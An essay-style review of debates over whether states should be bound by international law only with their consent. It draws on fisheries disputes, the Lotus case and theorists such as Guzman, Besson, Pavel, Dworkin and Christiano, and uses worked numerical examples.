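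Other coastal states were doing the same. By 1982, 55 of them claimed exclusive economic zones of two hundred miles and another 22 claimed fishing zones of that width. Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union opposed these extensions, but withholding their consent no longer kept the waters open. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states control of economic activity within two hundred miles and preserved other countries' right to sail there. A country that owns a fish stock suffers the loss if it depletes the stock, so it has a reason to conserve it.

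Fish that crossed the two-hundred-mile line remained a problem. In 1994 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization tried to regulate the catch of turbot off eastern Canada, but Spain and Portugal refused to accept its quota. Canada could exclude their boats from its own zone but not from the international waters beyond, so it adopted a law allowing its officers to board them there. Two days earlier, it had changed the terms on which it accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice to exclude disputes about such measures. In March 1995 Canadian vessels seized the Spanish ship *Estai* 245 nautical miles from Newfoundland. After a standoff, the two sides agreed to regulate the stock together.

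These disputes support Guzman's diagnosis, because negotiation achieved little until coastal states made it impossible to keep the old arrangement. They are less helpful for designing a remedy. No vote or court forced the fishing states to give way, and Iceland got what it wanted after losing its case. Coastal states were also claiming a valuable resource for themselves, a motive few states have when the benefit goes to everyone. Guzman presents the zones as an improvement but gives no figures for fish stocks before and after, and he accepts that corruption or short-sightedness can lead a sole owner to overfish. He also doubts that the method will spread, since no state can keep a share of a stable climate or of global health to itself.

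### The usual reading of *Lotus*

An upstream polluter bargains from a strong position because, on the usual reading of *Lotus*, states may do whatever no rule prohibits. The international lawyer An Hertogen objects that this reading lets a state that causes harm veto rules against that harm, because its conduct stays lawful until it agrees to stop. Hertogen defends the *Lotus* judgment itself but argues that lawyers have drawn the wrong principle from it.

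The familiar quotation leaves out part of the Court's reasoning. In the fuller passage, reproduced in Talmon (2012), in *General Course Reader*, the Court says that states establish rules to govern relations between "co-existing independent communities" or to achieve "common aims". On Hertogen's reading, international law therefore has two goals, coexistence and cooperation, and an unlimited freedom to act serves neither. For example, if an upstream state is free to poison a river, the downstream state loses some of its independence, which the Court was equally concerned to protect.

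Other defenders of the judgment doubt that it ever gave polluters so much freedom. Serdy (2026) argues that the absence of a prohibition is not a positive right, so a state that may lawfully build a factory can still breach another duty by running it. Serdy adds that states now face far more prohibitions than they did in 1927. Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, considers the theory behind *Lotus* outdated because law no longer comes only from the will of states. He thinks the presumption survives in a weaker form, under which conduct is lawful unless it breaks a prohibition, including one from a source the state never individually accepted.

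If they are right, a state has a veto only where other law does not already bind it. Foster, in *Due regard for future generations*, describes a long-standing general obligation on states not to use what is theirs in a way that injures others. Guzman's upstream polluter may therefore be breaking the law without having signed anything. But this obligation is too general to determine how many tonnes each factory may discharge. States usually need an agreement for that, and the polluter can still refuse to join one.

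Reversing the default would move the veto to other states. If our fifth state needed permission to pollute, the four would ask for at least 40. Polluting is worth only 15 to it, so the pollution would stop without a treaty, which is a better result than under *Lotus*. But if stopping cost the fifth state 60, the group would be better off letting it continue and compensate the others. Each of the four could then withhold permission to demand the 20 left over after everyone had received 10.

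### Where the argument claims too much

The premise that every affected state may refuse a rule is too broad. Guzman himself notes that countries harmed by OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, have no say in its members' agreements. A state can refuse to be bound by a treaty, but the treaty can often go ahead without it. Its refusal therefore blocks a solution only if the negotiators need every state's approval for the text or the solution depends on that state's participation.

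Even a state's right to stay out of an agreement is disputed. In *Mandatory Multilateralism*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2019) argue that international law often requires states to act multilaterally, so that their laws and practices respect sovereign equality and joint stewardship. They apply this argument to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, among other disputes. Such a duty would weaken a state's claim that it may walk away, but it would not settle which terms the state must accept.

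States may also consent to rules that leave them worse off. A government compares a treaty with what will happen if it refuses. If other states can make refusal worse than the present, as Iceland did, the government may consent to a loss. A government that expects to gain overall may also accept a procedure under which it will sometimes lose. The European Union's members did this in the Treaty of Lisbon, which expanded majority voting in 2009 after ten new members had made unanimity harder to reach. States can therefore agree to dispense with the consent requirement, although Guzman stresses how seldom they do so outside the European Union.

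The consent requirement also blocks bad rules. If the four states gained only 2 each and the fifth still lost 15, a majority would pass the rule and the group would be 7 worse off. A veto would prevent this. Guzman acknowledges this protection but argues that there is no reason to think the present balance is right. He gives good examples of valuable rules that failed, but he does not estimate how many harmful ones a weaker requirement would have let through. He argues convincingly that the consent requirement does serious harm, but less convincingly that this harm outweighs its protection in every area.

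### The case for treaties that benefit every party

In *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach (2013) start from much the same observation but give the opposite advice. They argue that negotiators should look for treaties that make at least one state better off and no party worse off, because states will reject anything else. They present this as a limit on what is feasible and deny that it is an ethical principle. Each state judges its own interests, and a treaty that satisfies its government may still be bad for its people.

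Posner and Weisbach base this limit on the record of past treaties. Most treaties deal with matters such as extradition, taxation and embassies, where each government gains something for its citizens. The United States supported the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer after concluding that even acting alone would serve its interests. They argue that human rights treaties are only an apparent exception, because liberal democracies made reservations where a treaty would have changed their practices, and authoritarian states mostly ignored what they had signed. International institutions nearly always give states a veto, a way out or some other means of avoiding decisions they dislike.

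On climate, they argue that cutting emissions would produce a surplus large enough to compensate even a state that had nothing to fear from warming. But states might demand more than the whole surplus. If our fifth state believed that justice entitled it to 45, no treaty would be possible, because the other four have only 40 to give. Posner and Weisbach make the same point about India, which could insist on a large share of the surplus but could not get more than all of it. They therefore want negotiators not to use a climate treaty to correct past wrongs or redistribute wealth.

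Securing consent can mean rewarding the states that do the most damage. In *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, Budolfson sets out the realist argument that a climate agreement cannot make today's citizens of powerful countries worse off, so the best realistic outcome involves compensating large emitters. He describes that outcome as intuitively unjust. Compensation may also weaken the incentive to act early, since a state that expects to be paid to cut emissions has a reason to wait for the offer.

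A more basic difficulty is that a treaty can make every party better off and still fail. In the ten-state example of emissions cuts, full cooperation has no losers to compensate, yet it fails because each state does better by leaving while the others keep cutting. Posner and Weisbach compare a treaty with the status quo, but a state tempted to free-ride compares joining with staying out and still benefiting from the others' cuts. Their principle therefore rules out treaties that states would certainly reject, but states may also refuse to join treaties that satisfy it.

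### Enforcement and soft law

Taking away the right to refuse would not solve the free-rider problem either. If a majority vote bound all ten states to cut their emissions, each would still gain 3.5 by disobeying while the others complied. In the five-state example, the fifth state would save 15 by ignoring the rule, so the others would have to be able and willing to impose a penalty greater than 15. Posner and Weisbach observe that no international institution has enforcement power of its own. This suggests that the real obstacle is weak enforcement. States can often obtain a holdout's consent if they can punish it, as the rich countries did with TRIPS, and they will gain little from outvoting a holdout they cannot punish.

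Guzman replies that a rule can change behaviour without perfect compliance. Another reason to think that consent matters as well as enforcement is that it affects who may lawfully use force or bring a case. Spain had not accepted the turbot quota, so Canada was enforcing a limit that did not bind the *Estai*, and it took care to keep the dispute out of court. If the quota had bound Spain, Canada would have had a stronger legal case, but it would still have needed a court with jurisdiction or had to put pressure on Spain itself. Enforcement is probably the greater problem when a rule places a heavy burden on a state, though a clear legal obligation may be enough to change what a government does when the burden is lighter.

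Guzman attacks consent strongly but proposes a modest remedy. He has some sympathy for a world body that could legislate by majority vote but considers it unrealistic, partly because states would have to consent to it. He mainly wants international organizations to issue more, and more forceful, recommendations and codes of conduct. Most of these organizations can adopt such soft law without every member's approval. Other governments and commentators would then press reluctant states to comply. He also expects some help from international courts, but they can rule only on cases brought to them. By 2012 the International Court of Justice had delivered only 104 judgments in disputes between states, and Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepted its general jurisdiction.

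Soft law can reduce the payment a holdout demands. If refusing brought our fifth state criticism and lost goodwill equivalent to a loss of 3, it would accept a payment of 12 instead of 15. If the pollution rule cost it only 2, it would comply without payment. Guzman makes roughly this claim when he says that some states would find it harder to resist beneficial policies that impose small costs on them. But he opens the article with nuclear weapons, a warming climate and vanishing fisheries, where the states that refuse often have a great deal to lose by complying. A recommendation would not have kept the Spanish fleet in port. He expects critics to object that the proposal is too weak, and also that it is too strong because it gives power to unelected organizations whose mistakes states could normally override only by unanimous consent.

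## What the consent requirement protects

Before attacking the consent requirement, Guzman quotes the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who advised people not to take down a fence until they know why someone put it up. A veto stops some harmful rules, as the five-state example showed, but defenders of the requirement believe it does much more.

### Do states keep the rules they chose?

There is no world police force to make a government obey a rule it voted against. A government that has ratified a rule has at least judged it better than the alternatives, and has usually had to persuade a parliament or several ministries. This matters because, as Besson notes, states carry out international law largely through their domestic law. A government that opposed a rule from the start has little reason to pass the statutes or hire the inspectors needed to carry it out. Guzman himself points out that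 some agreements last because each side complies only while the other does, and that such arrangements are more likely when both sides agreed to the rule.

Guzman nevertheless thinks the compliance argument proves little, because consent improves compliance by changing what the rules require. He writes that compliance would be perfect if the only rule of international law were that people must breathe in oxygen and breathe out carbon dioxide. Suppose that ten states would all obey a rule requiring each to cut its emissions by 1 unit, but only four would obey a rule requiring 5. Under the stricter rule, compliance falls from 100 to 40 per cent, but the total cut doubles from 10 units to 20. Guzman's own example is the law against war crimes. Combatants commit them in nearly every significant conflict, but the prohibition is worth having if they commit fewer because of it.

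The emissions example depends on the four complying states continuing to cut while the other six do not. If those four would stop in protest, the stricter rule achieves nothing. With a weapons ban, even a few violators can do great damage. The compliance argument is therefore most persuasive where cooperation is reciprocal or where one defector can ruin the result, as with several of the worst catastrophic risks.

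Consent does not guarantee compliance. Guzman points out that states have broken the prohibition on the use of force, as well as environmental, investment and human rights agreements, after accepting them. A state has the same incentives to cheat after signing a treaty as it had before. But he does not compare these records with compliance under rules that states never accepted, so we cannot tell from them whether consent makes compliance more likely.

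### An equal voice for democratic peoples

Besson's defence of consent does not depend on consent improving compliance. She starts from reasonable disagreement, meaning disagreement among people who argue in good faith and do their best to reason well. Two democracies might reasonably disagree about how much risk from a pesticide is tolerable, or about what rich countries owe poor ones. Besson thinks moral and social differences are greater between countries than within them.

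Besson does not conclude that consent gives international law its authority. Here she follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who points out that people can consent to do wrong, so agreement alone cannot explain why anyone ought to obey a law. On Raz's account, a law has authority over people if following it helps them do what they already have good reason to do. Besson thinks international law gains its authority mostly by coordinating states. If states have a moral duty to act together but disagree about how, one common rule is better than none, and each state has reason to follow it even if it would have preferred another.

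Consent then works as an exception to this authority. Raz allows that in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. A person may choose a spouse, for instance, even if a matchmaker would choose better. Besson applies the idea to democratic peoples. If a democratic state refuses a treaty or objects to a new custom, the rule remains valid and keeps its authority over other states, but the refusing state has no moral duty to obey it. On Besson's account, the duty applies by default and a state needs a justification for escaping it, whereas it would need none if consent were the source of the law's authority.

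A democratic country settles disagreements by majority vote and does not give each citizen a veto. Besson thinks the world is different because its people do not form a single democracy and do not have equal stakes in the decisions they would make together. States are still the main institutions through which people can hold power to account on a large scale. She would therefore protect each people's voice by requiring its state's consent.

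The exception applies only if consent is free, fair and informed. A state cannot use it against the conditions of democracy, such as basic political equality, or to escape an absolute duty such as the prohibition of torture. When a government ratifies a human rights treaty with a reservation the treaty does not permit, human rights bodies usually hold it to the whole treaty. Besson thinks this may be justified when core duties are at stake.

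Guzman had already argued that legitimacy does not require unanimity. He points out that most people would think it undemocratic to require unanimity for national laws. If most states have come to dislike an existing rule, a minority's power to keep it in place may even make the rule less legitimate. Besson can answer the comparison with national laws, because the world is not a single democracy. She has more trouble with the minority that blocks change, because one people's veto can frustrate the democratic choices of all the others. A veto also gives Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, the same power as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Besson concedes that equality among states conflicts with equality among individuals, and argues only that there is no better way yet to protect democratic self-government. That argument would fail if someone could design a better voting procedure.

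### Consent and the authority of courts

The consent requirement is especially visible in international courts. *The Shift from the Consensual to the Compulsory Paradigm in International Adjudication* (Romano, 2007) quotes the Permanent Court of International Justice's opinion on *Eastern Carelia*, which held that a state cannot be forced to settle a dispute by arbitration or any other peaceful means unless it agrees. In a national court, by contrast, a plaintiff does not need the defendant's agreement to sue.

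*The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law* (Lister 2011) defends a limited role for actual consent, drawing on John Locke's social contract theory. Locke thought that people without a government have to judge their own disputes, and that they escape this condition by agreeing to set up a common judge. David Hume objected that hardly anyone has ever agreed to be governed, and that few people could leave if they refused. Lister argues that cooperation between states differs from cooperation within them in ways that make actual consent possible and appropriate.

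This could apply to a court, because governments sign dated documents accepting its jurisdiction. A country that stays out can also carry on much as before, unlike a citizen who rejects the state. Lister makes an exception for peremptory norms, narrowly understood, which he thinks can be enforced without consent.

Grossman (2013) argues in *The Normative Legitimacy of International Courts* that consent and fair treatment of the litigants are not enough to make an international court legitimate, because courts also affect the rights and interests of others and shape future law. If two states ask a court what a fishing treaty means, the answer may influence later disputes between other countries, and fishermen elsewhere may lose their living. The two litigants cannot consent for those countries or fishermen. This limits Lister's argument but does not refute it, since a state's consent may still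 be necessary for a judgment against it, even if that consent cannot justify all the judgment's effects on others.

A court founded on consent also needs some limit on sudden withdrawal, or a state could accept the court's jurisdiction only until someone sued it. In April 1984 the United States changed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction three days before Nicaragua brought a case against it. The Court held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised in its declaration. Canada had made no such promise, so it could exclude disputes over its turbot measures, and the Court later ruled that it could not hear Spain's complaint about them.

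Follesdal's *The Significance of State Consent* offers a reason why such undertakings bind. When a state consents to a rule, it deliberately leads others to expect certain conduct from it, and they may plan accordingly. The state wrongs them if it then fails to act as they expected. Follesdal calls this the principle of non-manipulation.

### Weak states under pressure

A right to refuse should matter most to countries with little else to bargain with. Besson argues that equal consent lets small and weak states resist domination by large ones. But the right gives little protection if refusing is ruinous, as it may well have been for developing countries offered TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement.

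The United States also put pressure on weaker countries over the International Criminal Court. From 2002 it asked other governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the court. A law passed that year barred military aid to many of the court's members but allowed a waiver for those that made the promise. In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to about 35 countries. Around a hundred governments eventually signed agreements making the promise. Kenya and South Africa were among those that refused and lost aid.

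The right to refuse gave governments more protection here than it had with TRIPS. Each government could weigh a known amount of aid against its commitment to the court, and some decided they could do without the aid. The United States had to seek its exemption from each country separately and could not change the court's founding treaty. A country that depended on its export markets had no comparable choice over TRIPS.

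The law of treaties offers little help against economic pressure, which does not make consent invalid. The Vienna Convention's preamble refers to "free consent", a phrase that Craven, in *The Ends of Consent*, finds less clear than it sounds. *Consenting Is Not Willing* counts sixty-two uses of "consent" in the convention, more than half of them in provisions on what makes consent valid. Even a treaty signed under threat of force can sometimes bind a state. Follesdal notes that an aggressor may have to honour a peace treaty it signed only because of threats that the United Nations Charter permits.

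Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, draws a more useful distinction. She counts economic sanctions, like force, as interference because they are meant to leave the target with no reasonable alternative. An offer of a mutually beneficial exchange is not interference, since the other side can accept or reject it on its merits. By this test, TRIPS looks more like coercion than a bargain, because countries that rejected it would have lost trade terms they already had. The suspension of military aid is harder to classify. A donor has no general duty to give such aid, but the United States suspended it to punish a decision on another subject.

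Besson's theory handles coercion awkwardly. She holds that if a state's consent is not free, the exception no longer applies and the state must obey any rule that has authority on other grounds. This makes sense if a government took a bribe to refuse a rule, but a government bullied into accepting one loses the exception just when it most needs protection. Besson's best answer is probably that a rule obtained by bullying is unlikely to have authority on other grounds.

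### When a government does not represent its people

Besson concludes that only democratic states may rely on their refusal to consent as a reason not to obey. A dictator's veto gives his subjects no voice, so her reason for respecting a refusal doesn't apply. She regards every state as a potential democracy, but denies this exception to states below minimum democratic standards.

This reasoning may rule out too much if it applies to agreements as well as refusals. Follesdal points out that if consent binds because a government speaks for its citizens, it is hard to explain how a dictatorship can bind itself at all. Yet dictatorships and their treaty partners believe that it can, and there is good reason to hold dictatorships to agreements on matters such as climate change and piracy. Follesdal's principle of non-manipulation can explain why these agreements bind. A dictator can create expectations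 as deliberately as an elected president can, and a country that disarms because it trusts his signature is just as exposed if he breaks his word. Together, these arguments suggest that an undemocratic government's agreement can carry full weight while its refusal carries less.

van Rooyen (2019), in *The Legitimacy of International Law*, is more demanding about agreements. He argues that a state's consent is enough to make a rule legitimate only if the people of that state have authorised it, arguably through democratic deliberation. This is compatible with Follesdal's view if a treaty can create duties between governments without being legitimate towards the people who live under it. A dictator who signs away his country's fishing grounds may have to keep his word to the other government, although the fishermen who lose their living never authorised the deal.

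These distinctions are difficult to apply because someone has to decide which governments are democratic enough, and strong countries could use that judgment as an excuse to override weak ones. Guzman acknowledges that governments often fail to represent their people, but thinks the international system has to accept their authority unless countries are willing to examine how each state works internally. Overriding a dictator's refusal also does not give his subjects a voice, because the foreign governments imposing the rule would not have consulted them either.

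### Refusals that endanger others

Most of these defences concern a people's control over its own life, and they weaken when a refusal puts other peoples at risk. Some critics would therefore exclude consent from areas such as environmental protection and health. Besson replies that states already have a moral duty to coordinate in these areas before any of them can invoke the exception. But on her account, a democratic state that validly refuses a particular rule still has no duty to follow it. She also argues that democracies will not necessarily use consent to obtain selfish exemptions, because citizens and governments can act on moral reasons. That is true, but one selfish refusal to accept rules on weapons or pathogens may be enough to cause disaster.

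Besson's starting point seems to justify a narrower exception than the one she defends. A people that doubts the value of a rule, or thinks its share of the burden is unfair, may reasonably disagree with the others. A free-rider has no such disagreement, so Besson's argument doesn't justify protecting its refusal to consent. But governments rarely admit to free-riding and can easily present it as a dispute about fairness.

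Stilz argues that self-determination itself limits a state's right to refuse consent. She values self-determination because people have a strong interest in avoiding "alien coercion", meaning coercion that bears no relation to their own judgments and values. But an attacker cannot complain of alien coercion when his victim restrains him to prevent a stabbing. She argues by analogy that a people may govern itself only in ways compatible with the equal self-determination of others, and that enforcing common standards may sometimes require interfering with states. Like Pavel, she offers an alternative account of sovereignty.

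Stilz allows individual dissenters to be overridden only when their conduct is clearly inconsistent with any reasonable view of what they owe others. If the same threshold applies to states, a state that refused all limits on research that could start a pandemic would probably meet it, while one that disputed its share of emissions cuts might not. Her conditions for a legitimate climate authority also prevent one powerful state from acting as the judge. A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples would have to authorise the authority, its laws would have to be minimally just, and it would have to leave peoples room to set their own priorities. Stilz leaves open whether such an authority is feasible now.

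van Rooyen instead distinguishes between types of law. He concludes that consent may be necessary for the law of cooperation, as opposed to the law of coexistence, and he proposes an international harm principle to protect third parties from indirect harm. On this view, a country could plausibly refuse to help pay for an asteroid mission but could not claim the same freedom to let a dangerous pathogen escape. Emissions are harder to place. They harm other countries, which makes them a matter of coexistence, but states have to cooperate to decide how much each should cut and who should pay. A state might therefore have no right to refuse every limit on its emissions and still have a fair objection to the particular limit that the others propose.

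## Arguments for binding states without their agreement

A state that refuses a rule in good faith is harder to criticize than a free-rider. Suppose most governments want compulsory inspections of laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. They believe that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that kills 800 million people, and that inspections would halve that chance. One country with many such laboratories refuses because its scientists have studied the same evidence and put the chance at 1 in a million. Inspections would save an average of 400,000 lives a year if the majority is right, but only 400 if the country is right, and it may reasonably think the money for inspections would do more good in its hospitals.

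Several philosophers and lawyers argue that a state can have duties it never accepted. Their theories differ on how to treat such a state, and some would let it refuse.

### Why unlimited freedom may be insecure

Defenders of consent tend to assume that a state is freer when fewer rules bind it. Pavel disagrees, because a state's freedom also depends on what other states may do to it. She adapts an argument that Immanuel Kant made about individuals living without any public authority, in what philosophers call a state of nature. They have a right to freedom, but they disagree about what it includes, such as where one person's land ends and a neighbour's begins. A strong person can impose an answer but has no authority to do so, and others may resist. Nobody has an obligation to respect a neighbour's fence without some assurance that the neighbour will do the same. Kant concluded that people's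 rights are secure only under common laws. For states, the argument is:

1. A state's independence is valuable because it allows its citizens to govern themselves.
2. A state is independent only if other states respect its borders, its equal standing and its legal rights.
3. If every state may choose which rules bind it and interpret them for itself, no state can rely on that respect.
4. Sovereignty is therefore secure only under some common rules that no state can reject.

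Borders are the clearest example, because a government can claim any line on a map, but other governments have no duty to respect it without a general rule about borders. Pavel uses the Philippines to show that a state's freedom can also work against its own citizens. The country left the International Criminal Court while the court was investigating killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. In her view, the right to leave protected political leaders at the expense of the people in whose name they governed. Duterte still ended up in the court's custody in March 2025, because the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member.

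Pavel argues that states do not need a world state, even if individuals need a state to secure their rights. She points to the ozone treaties, which every state has ratified and nearly all obey, and to the European Union, whose 27 members share laws but may leave. These examples show that common rules can work without a world government. They give less support for binding states without their agreement, since every party to them consented.

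The argument also doesn't settle how many rules should be compulsory. It is strongest for rules about borders and the use of force, which are quite different from rules about laboratory inspections. Pavel extends it by arguing that a state loses some of its independence when it suffers from other states' pollution or free-riding. A foreign virus could have that effect, but compulsory inspections also reduce a country's independence, and by the doubting country's estimates they bring very little benefit.

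Pavel thinks states can have a shared will without being unanimous. She would discount dissenters that are unwilling to help create common rules, or whose alternative has too little support to be workable. The doubting country is willing to negotiate, so she could discount it only for its alternative's lack of support. That may be a practical reason to override the country, but it does not show that the country is wrong about viruses.

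### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means making someone do something for their own good. A government might object that compulsory rules are paternalistic, since it is the best judge of what is good for its citizens. Pavel replies that this objection does not apply to rules that stop a state from harming others. A ban on drunk driving protects the driver, but it is not paternalistic, because it also protects everyone else on the road.

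This is a good answer to the doubting country. Its government may know best what its own people want, but that gives it no special knowledge of how many foreigners a leaked virus would kill. Similarly, a driver who believes he drives well after drinking still has to take a breath test. Unlike states, though, drivers live under a legislature that can set the limit for everyone.

Pavel's reply works less well for some of the rules for solving collective action problems, which she defends as rules that prevent harm to others. A state that lets a virus escape harms other countries, but a state that declines to pay for vaccine research only fails to help them. Requiring that state to contribute might still be justified, but only by an argument about fair shares.

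### A second Vienna Convention

Pavel proposes to put her theory into law in three stages. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of experts that drafted the original Vienna Convention, would first draft a new version. States would then negotiate, change and adopt it, and it would initially bind only those that signed. Once enough time had passed and enough states had joined, its rules would become customary law and apply to all states.

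The new convention would keep the consent requirement for many treaties, such as those on borders or shared rivers. It would also list fields in which states decide by majority or supermajority vote. Pavel suggests the global commons, climate change, the use of force, compulsory judicial settlement of disputes, and protecting people from the most serious abuses. She offers these as examples and does not mention pandemics or dangerous technologies, so a field covering the laboratory rule would have to be added. A new declaration of states' rights and duties could accompany the voting rules. It would require states to submit disputes to impartial settlement, negotiate as equals and contribute resources to solving common problems.

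Pavel expects some critics to call the plan too radical. She answers that international law has changed just as much before, for instance with the United Nations Charter in 1945 and the founding of the World Trade Organization in 1994. She expects others to argue, as Besson does, that weak states need their right to refuse. Pavel considers this protection largely an illusion, because powerful countries can obtain consent by threats and then refuse to let a court examine what they did.

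Another objection is that voting protects a state's autonomy less than a veto does. Pavel accepts that majority rule protects autonomy only when the voters already have secure rights. When only white men with property could vote, legislatures regularly ignored everyone else's interests. Voting among states would likewise reproduce existing inequalities of power unless strong rights came with it. Her plan therefore depends on the declaration. If powerful states accepted the voting rules but weakened the declaration during negotiations, her own argument would be a reason to oppose the result.

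The plan also has to begin with consent, because states must adopt the new convention before it can bind anyone. This is coherent, because a state that signs gives delegated consent and can then be bound by a vote it loses. But the states most likely to stay out are the ones other governments most want to bind. Under Article 40, any of them already party to the present convention could keep its rules.

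The third stage is supposed to deal with these states, but customary law usually lets them avoid being bound too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* describes the standard doctrine that a custom does not bind a state that persistently dissents from it. The doubting country could start objecting while the custom was forming and never stop. The use of force presents an additional problem because the United Nations Charter prevails over conflicting treaties, and amending it requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. Pavel's plan might persuade many states to give up their vetoes over one another, which would be a considerable achievement, but it has no reliable way to bind a determined holdout.

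### A duty to repair the system of states

Dworkin, in *A New Philosophy for International Law*, wants to replace the consent theory altogether. The American legal philosopher presented his alternative in a 2011 lecture in Buenos Aires, and a longer article with the same title appeared in 2013, after his death. He thinks the consent theory is circular, particularly about custom. A practice becomes custom only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. If law depends on consent, a government can form that belief only by asking whether it has already consented. His own argument starts from what gives a government the right to rule:

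1. A government has the right to rule its people only if its power is legitimate.
2. Part of its power comes from the international system, which recognizes its borders and protects it from interference. Serious defects in that system therefore weaken the government's own legitimacy.
3. The system does have serious defects. It allows governments to terrorize their people, prevents others from rescuing them, and makes it very hard to coordinate on problems such as climate change and banking crises.
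4. Every government therefore has a duty to help reduce these defects.
5. Many possible rules would help. If history or practice has made one of them prominent, and its adoption by all states would significantly improve the system, states have a duty to accept it as law.

Dworkin calls the duty to join a prominent practice the principle of salience. He counts as legal only those moral duties that a court could properly enforce whenever a party asked it to. No court has such power over all states, so he asks readers to imagine one and consider what it should enforce.

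He also proposed a way to make a climate agreement binding on every state. The General Assembly would adopt a resolution allowing enforcement of any scheme that won four majorities. The scheme would need most of the votes in the Assembly, from countries that together contained most of the world's people. It would also need the support of most Security Council members, including most of the permanent ones. If every state voted, that would mean at least 97 of 193 votes in the Assembly, eight of 15 on the Council and three of the five permanent members, so no great power could block the scheme alone.

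A review on Jotwell objects that Dworkin never justifies the government's "standing duty to improve its own legitimacy". This is a serious gap, because a government that already rules well might ask how much more it must do and what it must sacrifice. Lefkowitz (2024), in *A new philosophy for international legal skepticism?*, raises the problem that present international law may not count as law by Dworkin's standard, which requires a coercive system to be committed to treating each person with equal concern and respect.

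If most states had adopted laboratory inspections, the rule would probably be prominent enough for the principle of salience. The principle also requires a significant improvement, however, which the doubting country disputes. Dworkin's imaginary court cannot settle that dispute, but a vote requiring the four majorities could, if states extended it beyond climate change. The country would probably lose the vote. Dworkin thought such a demanding requirement would answer objections based on world democracy. The outvoted country could accept that the procedure was fair and still doubt that the majority was right about the risk.

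### Aims that states may not refuse to pursue

Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, keeps the consent requirement but restricts the reasons for which a state may refuse. Like Besson, he values state consent as a means of holding power accountable to people. His argument for limiting it is:

1. Virtually any moral view requires the world to pursue certain aims, which states have already accepted. They are international security, protection from serious human rights violations, the avoidance of environmental catastrophe, the relief of severe poverty and a decent system of trade.
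2. These aims require large-scale cooperation.
3. States therefore have a duty to try to cooperate in pursuing them.
4. There is great uncertainty about the best methods, so states should have some freedom to reject one plan and try another.
5. This freedom does not include abandoning the aim or leaving the work to others.
6. A state may therefore refuse a treaty that serves one of these aims only if it has an adequate explanation.

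An adequate explanation does not have to be correct, but reasonable people must be able to accept it. The state must show a good-faith effort to solve the problem. It can argue that the treaty would not help and that something else might work better, or that the burden would be crushing or severely unfair. Christiano rejects as irrational any explanation that contradicts the vast majority of scientific opinion, and as unscrupulous any that amounts to free-riding. He also rejects a "morally self-defeating" refusal, in which a state holds out for its preferred scheme and wrecks one that would have advanced everyone's aims. Other states may pressure a government that refuses for such reasons, and may sometimes coerce it.

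Under Christiano's test, the doubting country's refusal is irrational, however sincere, if nearly all virologists believe that the risk is about 1 in 1,000. If experts are divided, the country may refuse as long as it makes a real effort to reduce the risk in another way. Because experts often disagree about rare catastrophes, the test gives refusals the most protection where there is the least evidence.

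His main reason for allowing refusals is also weaker for these risks. He wants states to experiment with different solutions and learn from the results. That makes sense for poverty relief, where governments can see a program fail and replace it. A failed experiment in laboratory safety might kill hundreds of millions of people before governments could replace it.

Disagreement among experts should also make the doubting country less confident. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the annual risk is 1 in a million, but accepts a 1 per cent chance that the others are right. It should then act on a risk of about 1 in 91,000 a year, and inspections would save about 4,400 lives a year on average, eleven times its original figure. It might still decide that inspections cost too much, but a government that gave no weight to the possibility that it was mistaken would hardly be acting in good faith.

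Unlike Pavel, Christiano opposes majority voting among states. One vote per state would favour people in small countries, as a veto does. If each person had one vote, China could always outvote Vietnam. He also worries that majorities would impose laws that do not fit a country's legal and political institutions, which may have taken centuries to develop.

He prefers pressure on a state to agree over a vote that binds it without agreement. This is in tension with his view that treaties should come from fair negotiations in which differences in economic and military power have little effect, because the countries best able to pressure a holdout are usually the powerful ones. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he and Stefan Sciaraffa acknowledge that many governments are unrepresentative and that fair negotiation is rare. They suggest that, on his principle, the present international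 system may have only limited legitimacy.

### Governments as trustees

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) compares a modern state to the owner of a small apartment in a crowded tower of two hundred families, none of whom has anywhere else to live. He says states used to be more like owners of large estates, far from their neighbours.

In a post for the *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti summarizes his three reasons why a government has duties to people outside its borders. First, a people cannot really govern itself if foreign governments make decisions that shape its life and give it no say. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government needs to justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes others an explanation. He concludes that governments are trustees for humanity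 as well as for their own citizens, whether or not other governments act as trustees too.

The duties he derives from this are modest. A government should consider how its policies affect foreigners, give those foreigners a voice, and accommodate their interests if it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may also have to accept some losses. He keeps the list short because states do not yet have an adequate way to share larger burdens. He also recognizes that colonial powers often claimed to act for humanity. His version of trusteeship therefore limits what a government may do but gives other states no right to intervene.

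In *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) make the stronger legal claim that the duty to act multilaterally, which they had already defended, applies to all matters of common concern, even without a treaty. The book's chapter *Climate Change* (2026) describes governments as having two roles. A government should bargain hard for its people as their representative, but as a joint steward of humanity it should also help to protect the environment and keep its own demands reasonable. It must negotiate in good faith, but does not have to accept any particular result in advance.

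Their example is the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, where China and India resisted a call to phase out coal power and accepted a "phasedown" instead. Criddle and Fox-Decent think this was plausibly consistent with both roles. If so, the duty leaves states much freedom over how much coal they burn. The example is also weak support for a duty that doesn't depend on consent, because the chapter bases the obligation to negotiate partly on the two countries' agreement to take part in the talks.

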